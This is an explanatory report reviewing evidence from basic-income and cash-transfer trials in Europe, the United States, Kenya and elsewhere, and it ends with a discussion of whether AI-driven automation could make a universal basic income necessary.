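Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024 and compared them with nearly 1,600 others. According to the Frankfurt School, a business school involved in the research, participants were working people aged 21 to 40 who took home €1,100 to €2,600 a month, so the payment raised their take-home income by 46% to 109%. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, about 140,000 private donors funded the trial, and its partners included DIW, an economic research institute, and Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that promotes basic income.

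*Basic Income and Labor Supply* reports that the German trial had no effect on whether people had a job, and found a small, statistically insignificant shift towards part-time work. The treatment group was small, so the trial rules out a mass exit from work but not the fall of about 4 percentage points that OpenResearch found in its American trial. If nine in ten people in each group had a job, the 95% interval around an estimate of zero would run from about minus 5.5 to plus 5.5 points.

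*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found large improvements in mental health and well-being among the trial's recipients, along with higher savings. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reported that recipients also gave nearly 8% of the money to charity or to family and friends.

From 2022, Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts pilot paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week for three years, with about 1,000 other eligible applicants as a control group. A cost-benefit analysis for the Irish government in 2025 found that recipients earned over €500 a month more from the arts and about €280 less from other work. It estimated €1.39 in benefits for each euro of public money, including the estimated value of well-being and of the public's enjoyment of art. The government decided to continue the scheme. Many artists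 take other jobs only to support their art, so the results are weak evidence of how a cleaner or a clerk would respond.

### Cash for mothers of newborns

Baby's First Years is the strongest test so far of whether money alone helps young children develop. In 2018 and 2019, researchers visited maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Minneapolis–St Paul and the Omaha area and recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line. They randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20. They first promised 40 months of payments and later extended them to 76.

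At age one, children in the higher-payment group seemed to have more of the fast brain activity that earlier studies had linked to learning. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues tested the children again at about age four, when the larger payments had added up to about $16,000, and reported the results in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (2025). They had chosen seven outcomes in advance, including vocabulary, self-control, behaviour, early reading skills and fast brain activity, and found no statistically significant difference on any of them. They had predicted an improvement on six, but only two of the estimates were in the predicted direction.

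The trial was large enough to detect a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. The follow-up included 95% of mothers in the higher-payment group and 88% in the other group, but adjusting for this difference did not change the results. In a 2026 paper, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues analysed the brain recordings more closely and no longer found group differences in the fastest frequencies. Slower alpha waves were somewhat stronger in the higher-payment group, but the researchers had not chosen that measure in advance.

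The Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Regular, Monthly Unconditional Cash Gift Increases Families' Time and Money on Children* (2025) reports that mothers who received the money spent more on children's goods and more time on early learning activities through age four. However, they were no less stressed than other mothers and reported as much material hardship. Their children had more books and reading time but did not score higher.

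Perhaps the payment was too small. It came to 18% of the average mother's income, and inflation reduced its value. But earlier studies had found that school-age children did better when their families received similar sums. The children's ages might explain the difference, or the conditions, such as having a job, that came with most of those earlier benefits. The pandemic may also have masked the payment's effects, since these mothers were eligible for about $15,000 in tax credits and relief payments in 2021 alone, but the extra spending on children in Baby's First Years was steady before, during and after the pandemic. Tests after six years of payments may help settle this, but Baby's First Years' *Publications* listed no results from them as of June 2026.

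### American city trials

Stockton, California, did much to start the recent wave of city pilots. Its programme, SEED, gave 131 people $500 a month for two years from February 2019 and compared them with 200 others. In the first year, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40%, while in the control group it rose from 32% to 37%. Advocates quoted these figures widely. Corinth and Mayhew estimate that the payments raised employment by 7 percentage points, but with groups this small, chance could move the estimate by about 11 points either way. Recipients also reported less distress and steadier incomes, but those gains faded when the pandemic arrived.

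Three other cities ran far larger trials. Los Angeles paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, Compton paid 695 people an average of $500 a month for two years, and Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid 1,067 people about $300 a month for nine months. Corinth and Mayhew estimate that employment fell by 4 percentage points in Los Angeles and 5 in Compton, and hardly changed in Chelsea. The Los Angeles estimate is the least reliable because more than half of the participants dropped out.

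Results varied much more among the local trials that reported in 2025. The largest, in Rochester, New York, had 351 recipients of $500 a month and a control group of 1,000. Employment there was 12 percentage points higher with the payments. The estimated effect was plus 10 points in Oakland, zero in Newark and minus 19 in Montgomery County, Maryland. If everyone had answered the surveys, the 95% intervals would be roughly plus 6 to plus 18 points in Rochester and minus 29 to minus 9 in Montgomery County. Those ranges are too far apart for chance to be a good explanation. The two programmes may have reached different kinds of people, but drop-out and differences in how evaluators measured employment could also produce a gap like this, even if the cash had the same effect in both places.

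### What pooling the American trials shows

Corinth and Mayhew averaged the results of 30 American randomised trials, including OpenResearch's, which should cancel out some of the noise. The mean effect on employment was an increase of 0.8 percentage points, and the median was a decrease of 0.5. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, the mean effect was a decrease of 3.2 points, which implies a mean increase of 1.4 points in the other 26.

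A simple mean gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,202. Weighting the 30 estimates by number of recipients gives an average of about minus 0.4 points, but the Los Angeles trial then makes up 30% of the total weight despite its high drop-out. Neither average is as convincing as OpenResearch's estimate, which comes from a trial with payroll records and low drop-out. The large trials also fit earlier research on extra income better than the small ones. The large trials' results imply that a 10% rise in household income lowers employment by about 1.8%, a little above the usual range for other kinds of unearned income.

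Economic Security Project, which helped to fund Stockton's pilot, gives a more optimistic summary in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026). It reviewed more than 40 programmes and concluded that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". Its evidence includes a substantial rise in full-time work among participants in nearly 60% of programmes. But the review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many of the programmes also began while the job market was recovering from the pandemic, so full-time work would have risen in many of them without any payments.

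University of Chicago Urban Labs was stricter about which trials it used in its work for officials in Cook County, Illinois. It used only OpenResearch's trial, Baby's First Years and Compton, and warned that advocates often highlight the more exciting findings and pass over trials that found no effect.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main trials. "Points" are percentage points of employment. Where a row has two numbers, the first is the number of people paid and the second is the number in the control group.

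| Trial | Payment | Length | Sample | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US negative income tax experiments, 1968–82 | Guarantee of 50–135% of the poverty line, reduced as families earned | Mostly 3 or 5 years | About 8,700 families in all | Hours: husbands −7%, wives and single mothers −17% |
| Mincome, Winnipeg | Guarantee, reduced as families earned | 3 years | 821 couples in all | Hours: husbands −8%, wives −26% |
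| Finland | €560 a month | 2 years | 2,000 / about 173,000 | No significant change in first year |
| Stockton | $500 a month | 2 years | 131 / 200 | +7 points |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month (control group $20) | 76 months | 400 / 600 | −1 point |
| Chelsea | About $300 a month | 9 months | 1,067 / 730 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month (control group $50) | 3 years | 1,000 / 2,000 | −4 points |
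| Compton | $500 a month on average | 2 years | 695 / 1,402 | −5 points |
| Germany | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 122 / about 1,580 | No significant change |
| Los Angeles | $1,000 a month | 1 year | 3,202 / 4,992 | −4 points |
| Ireland (artists) | €325 a week | 3 years | 2,000 / about 1,000 | More arts income, less from other work |
| Rochester | $500 a month | 1 year | 351 / 1,000 | +12 points |

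Some of the variation comes from who took part. Hours fell by the largest percentage among wives in the 1970s, when many families treated a wife's wage as a second income they could do without. Most American wives now work, so a similar plan would probably have a smaller effect on them today. Corinth and Mayhew still found slightly larger falls in employment in trials with more married people and in trials with higher household incomes. Unemployed Finns had almost no hours to cut, so the payments could only affect whether they found a job.

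Payments in the American trials added between 18% and 87% to household income, but trials with larger increases did not report larger falls in employment. The estimates may simply be too noisy to show such a pattern.

Every negative income tax experiment reduced the payment as people earned more, which gave them an incentive to work less beyond the effect of receiving the money (a substitution effect). Most recent trials paid a fixed sum. This difference probably helps explain why reported earnings fell so much more per dollar in Seattle and Denver than in the OpenResearch trial, though hidden income also contributed. Finland increased the incentive to work by letting people keep the payment when they found a job, and saw little response. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people who already have jobs may be more sensitive to such incentives than people who have been out of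 work for a long time.

How long people expect the money to last seems to matter too, as the five-year plans in Seattle and Denver suggest. Corinth and Mayhew also cite a study of American lottery winners, who cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. Winners get a lump sum they can spread over a lifetime and are not a sample of poor people. Still, their response is a reason to think a permanent payment could reduce earnings by more than a short trial shows.

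All 30 American trials overlapped with the pandemic or the high inflation that followed it. School closures and relief payments could have made the effect on work larger or smaller. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear pattern by date, but parents who got extra money from the 2021 child tax credit cut back on work about twice as much per dollar as recipients in the four largest trials. The pandemic may therefore have made people, or at least parents of young children, unusually willing to leave jobs.

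### Findings that recur and findings that do not

Recipients rarely wasted the money. In Stockton, food was the largest category of purchases on the cards that carried the payments, and alcohol and tobacco made up less than 1%, although the cards could not track spending in cash. Mothers in Baby's First Years who got the larger payment did not report more drinking or drug use than those who got the smaller one. Recipients commonly spend more on necessities, but not in every trial. Compton's recipients spent about $300 a month less than the control group and paid down their debts instead, and their income from other sources fell by about $330 a month.

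Most of the better trials also found small to moderate reductions in work, with Finland and Germany as the main exceptions. The reanalysed 1970s data suggest larger reductions among wives. No trial found that recipients left work in large numbers. Some cities reported large gains in employment, but no trial with a large sample and little drop-out has found such gains.

Health results are much less consistent. The German trial found large gains in mental health, while OpenResearch found gains that faded within two years and Baby's First Years found none among mothers. The German payment was larger relative to income than most American ones, and its recipients all had jobs and lived in a country with near-universal health insurance. Any of these factors, or chance in a group of 122, could explain the difference. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in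 high-income countries* (2024), a systematic review, found limited evidence that a guaranteed income does better than existing social assistance. It concluded that payments on top of existing benefits may reduce mental distress, and that a full guaranteed income may reduce food insecurity and keep young people in school longer.

The best evidence so far shows no measurable gain in young children's development after four years of payments. Supporters can reasonably reply that effects may appear later, as they did for children in the American housing-voucher trial. But those families had changed neighbourhoods, and nobody yet knows whether monthly payments can also produce delayed effects.

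## Payments to whole communities and payments with no end date

In most trials of temporary payments, recipients live among neighbours who get nothing, and everyone knows when the money will stop. A permanent payment to everyone could also change the economy around each recipient. A restaurant can replace one cook who quits without raising the wage, but if a tenth of the town's cooks quit, restaurants may have to raise wages and prices. Local shops could hire more staff if every household spent more. Norms might change too, because people may find it easier to work less when their friends do. A promise of money for decades could also persuade someone to start a business when a two-year promise would not.

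Researchers can measure these effects only by paying whole communities or by studying payments that already go to everyone. The largest trials that paid whole communities took place in rural Kenya.

### Four kinds of village

In 2018 GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor people through their mobile phones, began paying every adult in 195 Kenyan villages. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, describe the first two years. A lottery divided 295 villages into four groups:

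- In 44 villages, each adult gets $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years.
- In 80 villages, each adult got the same monthly payments for two years.
- In 71 villages, each adult got about $500 at the start, which was worth as much as the two-year payments.
- In 100 villages, nobody got anything.

The daily amount is enough for basic food and perhaps some health care and schooling. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) puts the grant at about $50 a month, which is close to what a couple receives. Payments go to individuals, so a woman who leaves her partner keeps hers. Within a village, the 12-year payment has every feature of a UBI, though donors fund it and it will end.

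Interviewers returned between October 2019 and January 2020 and reached 97% of the sampled households. By then the three paid groups had received about the same amount of money, so any difference between them comes from how the money arrived and what people expected to happen next. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the team had registered its main outcomes in advance.

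The table shows effects relative to villages without payments. Dollar figures are adjusted for Kenya's lower prices, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Average without payments | 12-year payments | Two-year payments | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses per village, including farms | 73 | +14%* | +5% | +20%* |
| Monthly business revenue per village | $150,200 | +41%* | +15% | +72%* |
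| Monthly revenue minus costs | $54,500 | +52%* | +27% | +65%* |
| Hours worked per household per year | 2,752 | +2% | +4% | +3% |
| Yearly household income, excluding payments | $2,518 | +20% | +27% | +51%* |
| Yearly household spending | $7,867 | +5% | +8%* | +7% |
| People with signs of clinical depression | 47% | −8 points* | −7 points* | −4 points* |

People did not work less overall. In the 12-year villages, the 95% interval for the change in hours worked runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 7%. But the type of work changed. The average household did about 100 fewer hours of paid work for others over the year, mostly on farms, and about 96 more hours in its own non-farm business. Shops accounted for most of the growth. Employers seem to have replaced the farm workers with people from outside the village, and the wages they paid these outsiders rose.

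The trial provides clearer evidence of growth in business than in household income. In the 12-year villages, profits from non-farm businesses rose by $693 per household, but wages fell by $276, and the estimated effect on total income is too imprecise to rule out zero. The trial also provides little evidence about inflation. Prices in nearby markets did not change significantly, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out meaningful rises or falls.

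Households received about $3,000 each and kept a good part of it as assets, with savings, livestock, equipment and household goods rising by a total of between $580 and $1,150. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' net worth did not rise. Kenyan recipients also reported that their land was worth much more, although few had bought any. Some had improved their buildings, and the villages may have become more attractive places to live. The number of households in the lump-sum villages grew by 13%.

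The 12-year payments raised spending on food by about 10% and reduced depression, but had no measurable effect on children's growth or schooling. Recipients reported drinking no more than other people did, despite critics' frequent worries about alcohol, and were less likely to say that their neighbours drank every day.

### Why short monthly payments led to less business

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the pattern to investments that people cannot make a little at a time, such as a shop, which needs premises and stock before it earns anything. In one simulation, a household starts with $1,432 and could open a business for $2,900. Monthly payments add $131 to its income. Even if the household saved all of that, it would need 11 months to cover the gap. Saving is also hard in these villages, because only 13% of households had a bank account and money kept at home can lose its value.

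A household with the lump sum can open the business at once. A household with 12 years of payments has to save first, but it can then expect another decade of income to put into the business. With two years of payments, much of the extra money is gone by the time the household has saved enough, so the simulated household spends more on daily needs instead of investing. If the business costs only $1,450, all three households open it immediately. The advantage of a lump sum or a long promise therefore depends on the price of a useful investment relative to the size of the payments.

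Some of the evidence for this account comes from savings clubs, in which members pay in regularly and take turns to collect the whole pot. People in the 12-year villages paid in about 70% more than people in villages that received no payments, compared with 16% more in the lump-sum villages and 8% more in the two-year ones. But the researchers asked in 2022 about the previous three years, and the two-year payments had stopped for most of that time, so the gap may partly reflect who still had spare cash.

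Other possible explanations are that people with a guaranteed income take more risks, or that they open shops because they expect their neighbours to have money for years. Household debt did not rise in the 12-year villages, so people there do not seem to have borrowed against future payments.

The advantage of the 12-year payments over the two-year payments is also less certain than that of the lump sum. The lump-sum villages clearly had more businesses and revenue than the two-year villages. If the 12-year and two-year payments had the same effect, a gap as large as the one between those villages would still appear by chance in about one in seven or eight trials.

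The short monthly payments did raise spending at least as much as the other payments, and they slightly improved children's height and weight. The lump sum reduced depression only about half as much as the 12-year payments, perhaps because people who had invested everything had no further income to fall back on. A government that mainly wants people to start businesses might prefer a grant, which costs far less than 12 years of payments, though monthly payments seem to give more peace of mind.

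The researchers contacted households again during the pandemic in 2020. According to *How does a basic income affect recipients during COVID-19*, payments still modestly reduced hunger, sickness and depression, but recipients lost the income gains from their new businesses, such as shops, when customers stopped coming. GiveDirectly will pay the 12-year villages until about 2030, so the main results cover only the first two years of those payments.

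### How a dollar of cash became $2.50 of output

An earlier Kenyan trial was better designed to measure effects on neighbours and prices. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly gave one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya County. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, used two lotteries across 653 villages. The first assigned groups of villages to high or low intensity. The second chose two thirds of the villages in high-intensity groups and one third in low-intensity groups to receive grants. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, got the money. The researchers could then compare people who got nothing but lived near many recipients with those who lived near few.

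Non-recipients gained nearly as much as recipients. About 18 months after the grants began, they were spending 13% more than they would have otherwise. The extra money came from higher earnings, mostly wages, because recipients were spending at local businesses. It did not come from savings or from gifts from recipients. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages with grants and by 48% in villages without them. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving.

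A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would have missed much of this, because the neighbours' gains would have made the cash look less effective.

The researchers summed up these effects in a local transfer multiplier. It is the total increase in the area's output, after adjusting for inflation, divided by the amount of cash that arrived:

multiplier = extra local output over 29 months ÷ cash transferred

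They measured the extra output in two ways, by adding up spending and by adding up income. For each dollar transferred, households spent an extra $1.20 on everyday goods and services and $0.84 on durable goods and housing, while businesses invested an extra $0.48 and added $0.07 to their inventories, for a total of $2.58 after rounding. Profits rose by $1.68, wages by $0.69, income from capital by $0.06 and business taxes by $0.04, for a total of $2.47. The two totals are close, though in principle they should be equal because one person's spending is another's income.

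A dollar can generate more than a dollar of output when people spend it again locally. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar, and about 76 cents of this became income for people in the area. If those people, and each later group who earned from their spending, also spent 76% of their new income locally, the total would be 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 3.2.

The estimate is much less precise than the agreement between the two methods suggests. Their average is 2.5, with a standard error of 1.39, so the 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 5.2. The data make a negative multiplier unlikely, but on either measure alone the researchers could not rule out a value below 1 at the usual confidence level. They also had few interviews from the months just after the grants arrived. Leaving out the first nine months gives a multiplier of 2.1 for spending and 1.4 for income.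 Filling the gap with data from an earlier study gives 3.1 for spending. If a fifth of spending paid for goods from outside the area, the researchers' upper limit, the spending multiplier falls to about 2.05.

Knight (2026), in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*, repeats the $2.50 figure without a margin of error. The article describes GiveDirectly's newer programme in Malawi, which is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each. Residents of one village have opened a food stall, a rest house and a makeshift cinema since the money arrived, but it is unclear how many of these businesses would have opened without it.

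### Why a rich economy may respond differently

Kenyan businesses could sell more without raising prices because many were idle for much of the day. The average non-farm business in the grant villages had 1.9 customers an hour. A miller has to buy a whole machine and wait beside it, even if villagers bring only enough grain for two hours' work. When customers have more money, the miller can double output without buying another machine or hiring anyone.

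Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, measured this spare capacity by observing workers and recording how long machines ran. In their rural sample, 90% of businesses had only one worker, the owner. Businesses in remote places had the most idle time. Their model of the Siaya grants produced a multiplier of 1.5 with inflation of 1.3%, and smaller multipliers in busier, urban conditions. National surveys show that American firms use their capacity over 20% more intensively than firms in Nigeria or Sierra Leone. Busy firms are more likely to respond to new customers by raising prices.

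Inflation may stay low because an area has spare capacity or because shops can easily bring in goods from elsewhere. In the second case, more of the money leaves the area. In *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, Kim and VanVuren (2026) used data collected before the payments in a Malawian trial to predict its results. They found that the villages had a lot of idle capacity but also bought many supplies from outside. They predicted a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.5, which the trial's results will test. In their model, some households leave their farms to compete for the same customers, which reduces farm output without increasing total sales.

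Even in a rich country with idle workers, the source of the money would matter. Foreign donors paid for the Kenyan grants, so nobody in Siaya had to spend less to fund them. Taxpayers in the same economy would fund most of a national UBI. If a recipient spends 90 cents of an extra dollar and the taxpayer who provides it cuts spending by 60 cents, demand rises by only 30 cents. A central bank worried about inflation might then raise interest rates and offset some of that increase. Egger and colleagues note that American studies of government spending often find local multipliers of 1.5 to 2.0. But those studies compare regions that received more and less federal money, so they largely exclude the effects of taxes and interest rates that apply to the whole country.

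The Kenyan trials therefore do not give a multiplier that policymakers can apply to the United States or Europe.

### Infant deaths and the years after a grant

Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, collected records of more than 100,000 births in the same 653 villages in Siaya and estimated that the cash grants led to 48% fewer deaths before age one. The effect faded quickly when a grant arrived more than three months from a birth. They also found that women worked about half as much around childbirth and that more of them gave birth in hospital. Working less was probably part of how the money helped, so lower employment is not always a bad outcome.

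GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports early results from a later follow-up in Siaya. Up to seven years after the grants, recipients were spending about 12% more than similar households that got nothing. GiveDirectly has not yet published the full results and expects ten-year findings within a year. Gains are not always steady. In Uganda, young people who received a one-off grant earned more than those who did not for about four years, but the gap had largely closed by year nine. After 12 years, during the pandemic, the men who had received grants were again doing better.

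Studies from other poor countries also suggest that cash does not reduce work. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the abstract of a review that combined 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the programmes increased labour supply. Where people lack the money to start a business, a payment can create new work. Most workers in rich countries work for employers, so they are more likely to use the same money to work less.

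### Alaska, Iran and the Eastern Cherokee

Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and they expect it to continue. Because everyone in the state qualifies, there is no Alaskan control group. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2018) instead compares Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that matched Alaska as closely as possible before 1982. The difference between the two after that date estimates the dividend's effect.

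Employment did not change, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that the extra income may have led some people to work less, but that spending of the dividend created enough jobs for others to offset this. This explanation fits the finding that employment responded more positively in industries that serve local customers than in industries that sell outside the state.

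The dividend's small size limits what the finding can show. If employment fell in proportion to the OpenResearch result, a payment of $1,500 a year would reduce it by about half a percentage point, and a comparison between one state and a blend of others could easily miss a change that small. Oil also affected Alaska's economy in many other ways.

Iran's payments were much larger relative to income. In late 2010, the government began cutting subsidies for energy and bread and sending nearly every household cash instead. Banerjee and colleagues put the initial payment at 28% of median income and count Iran and Alaska as the only two true UBIs that anyone had evaluated. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2017) compared changes in work among people more and less affected by the payments and found no general fall in work. But the subsidy cuts made fuel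 and bread more expensive, so many families were not much richer overall, and inflation soon reduced the value of the cash. The study is good evidence that Iranians did not stop working when the monthly payments began, but weaker evidence about how a large permanent rise in income would affect work.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, has shared casino profits among its members since the 1990s. Researchers had begun following a group of local Cherokee and non-Cherokee children before the casino opened. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) compared how the Cherokee and non-Cherokee children fared as the payments arrived. An extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households was associated with about one more year of education by age 21 and fewer minor crimes. Parents did not work noticeably less. GiveDirectly cites later studies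 that found lower rates of substance use disorders among the children as adults.

These results are more encouraging than those of Baby's First Years, which found no gain in young children's development. The Cherokee children were older when the money started, and their families could expect it to continue. However, the casino also brought jobs and money for public services, which could have helped the children too. The tribe did not assign the payments by lottery, so researchers cannot fully separate the effects of the payments from those of the jobs and services.

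### What lottery winners do

Lotteries give lasting income to randomly chosen people in a rich country. *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) surveyed Massachusetts lottery winners whose prizes came in yearly instalments over 20 years, which is much closer to a basic income than a single cheque is. It estimated that winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of yearly prize money.

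Swedish lottery winners also worked somewhat less. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize and stayed lower for years. Golosov, Graber and colleagues, whose American study produced the figure of 52 cents per dollar, used tax records and converted each prize into a stream of yearly income, so their estimate depends partly on that conversion. They estimate that tax rates under a UBI would have to be about 10% higher than if nobody changed how much they worked, because people would earn less.

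The range from 11 to 52 cents is wide, and the OpenResearch estimate of 16 cents for recipients' own earnings lies inside it. Most lottery winners do not stop working. But lottery studies, like pilots with scattered recipients, do not measure the local demand seen in Kenya or the effects of the taxes that a national UBI would need.

### Taxes and the next generation

Daruich and Fernández (2024) tried to include those taxes and their effects over several generations in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*. They built a model of the American economy in which parents invest in their children's skills, young people decide whether to go to college, and adults work and save while at risk of losing their jobs. They then added a UBI, funded by higher taxes, that gives every household an income at the poverty line.

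In the model, most adults alive when the policy starts would vote for it. Its main supporters are older workers without college degrees, who gain security and have little time left to pay the higher taxes. Future generations would be worse off on average. If people could choose before knowing which family they would be born into, they would prefer an economy without the UBI.

Taxes harm later generations mainly by making skills less rewarding. Suppose a degree raises someone's pay by $20,000 a year. The graduate keeps $15,000 at a tax rate of 25%, but only $11,000 at 45%. At the higher rate, some students will decide college is no longer worth the cost, and parents may invest less in their children for the same reason. A less skilled workforce earns less, so the government has to raise tax rates again to pay for the same UBI. This cycle takes decades, so a three-year trial could not detect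 it.

The result assumes a large payment funded by taxes. A smaller payment would need smaller tax rises, and money from a resource fund could avoid much of the tax effect, although the government could have used that money for something else. The result depends especially on how parents and students respond to lower rewards. The loss of skills would be smaller if young people choose college mostly for other reasons, or if governments spend more on schools.

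Cash could also improve children's skills directly. The model allows for this because poor parents in it cannot borrow freely against their children's future earnings, but the harm from taxes outweighs the benefit. The balance could be better than the model predicts if cash helps children as much as the Cherokee results suggest, but Baby's First Years has so far found little benefit to offset the harm from taxes. The evidence from Kenya, Alaska and the Cherokee does not contradict the model's tax effects, because recipients there did not pay for the money through higher taxes on their work.

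Daruich and Fernández also tested a version of their model in which automation makes people more likely to lose their jobs. A UBI then becomes more valuable, especially to current workers whose skills are becoming outdated and who cannot easily retrain. They suggest it might serve as a temporary policy for those workers while better education prepares the next generation for the jobs that remain.

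## The argument that automation will make a basic income necessary

In Daruich and Fernández's model, automation makes jobs less secure, but most people still work for a living. Several heads of AI companies think AI could take over so much paid work that many people could no longer live on wages, and that governments would then have to support them with a basic income or something like it.

### Five premises

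The argument depends on five premises, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Premise | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| AI can replace most paid work | Employers keep paying people for large areas of work even when capable AI is cheap and easy to get |
| New tasks will not absorb the people who lose their old ones | Most displaced workers find jobs at similar pay within a few years, and employment holds steady as AI spreads |
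| Wages fall below what people need, or jobs vanish | Ordinary pay keeps up with the cost of living while machines take over more tasks |
| Output remains large enough to share | National income stagnates, or most of the gains go to owners abroad whom the government cannot tax |
| No narrower policy reaches enough people | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining keep most of the affected people out of poverty |

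The premises about replacement, new tasks and wages are empirical predictions. The other two also involve judgement, because people can disagree about how much output is "enough" and how many people a narrower programme can acceptably miss. The argument also needs the moral premise that everyone should have enough to live on whether or not they work. Its supporters often leave this premise unstated, and labour-market data cannot settle it.

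The argument holds only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it in the table were true, would give the whole argument a chance of about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A government might reasonably prepare for an outcome with those odds without concluding that a basic income will be necessary.

### How automation changes labour's share of income

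The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used model of how automation affects workers. In the model, production is a list of tasks, such as checking an invoice or fitting a door, and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises output, so employers want more people for the tasks that machines can't do. In what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as programming did after computers arrived.

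Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and buyers spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of the tasks, so workers receive 60% of all income. The table shows what can happen when machines take over ten of those 60. In the last row, ten new tasks for people replace ten obsolete ones that machines were doing.

| Situation | Tasks done by people | Total income | Labour share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
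| At the start | 60 | $1,000 | 60% | $600 |
| Machines take ten tasks, income grows 10% | 50 | $1,100 | 50% | $550 |
| Machines take ten tasks, income grows 30% | 50 | $1,300 | 50% | $650 |
| Machines take ten tasks, income grows 10%, ten new tasks appear | 60 | $1,100 | 60% | $660 |

Without new tasks, income has to grow by 20% to keep total wages at $600. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that displace people without raising output much, such as self-checkout tills. While people still have plenty of tasks, mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly offset displacement in the United States for four decades after the Second World War. Since the late 1980s, displacement has been faster and new tasks have appeared more slowly.

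If machines took over all 100 tasks, the labour share in this example would be zero no matter how much output grew. People could still offer to work, but an employer who can get a job done by AI for $3 an hour has little reason to pay a person more.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model how AI could shift income from workers to the owners of hardware. Their model combines human thinking, AI and physical capital, which includes computers and robots. While AI is only a tool that people must direct, human thinking remains scarce. Labour then keeps a stable share of income, and AI's share shrinks towards zero as AI becomes abundant. Once AI can do every essential task alone, people compete with it directly and labour's share collapses. Hardware is then the scarce input, and its owners eventually receive almost all the income.

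Between these extremes, some essential tasks still require people. Wages for those tasks could be high because the rest of production would depend on them, though many displaced workers might compete for that work. Growiec and colleagues also note that automating physical work may take longer than automating mental work, which would help manual workers for a while. They deliberately leave people's preferences out of the model, so it can't show how much work would remain because customers want a human nurse or musician.

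### What AI leaders have said

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that long-term income support will "likely be necessary" for much of the workforce if AI displaces many people and permanently reduces the demand for labour. The options in the essay include universal basic income and accounts that would give everyone some capital. Amodei sees "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, and wants governments to try to prevent it. The essay's earlier steps include better data, retraining grants, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job.

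Some coverage made this sound less conditional. In *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, Hogg (2026) first reports that Amodei called on governments to tax AI companies to fund a UBI, and mentions the condition only later. Hogg also notes that Amodei had earlier suggested AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

In his essay, Amodei gives two reasons why labour markets recovered from earlier technologies, but doubts that they will be enough this time. The first is the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper, people can buy so much more of it that total demand for the resources used to make it rises. If AI let one programmer do the work of two, but customers wanted three times as much software, companies would need more programmers. The second is comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, its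 owners would gain by using their limited computing power where its advantage was greatest and leaving other work to people.

The essay argues that AI may advance too fast for these mechanisms to work. Speed alone would justify only temporary help while people caught up. Demand for labour would fall permanently only if AI took over new tasks about as fast as they appeared. Amodei thinks this could happen because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on.

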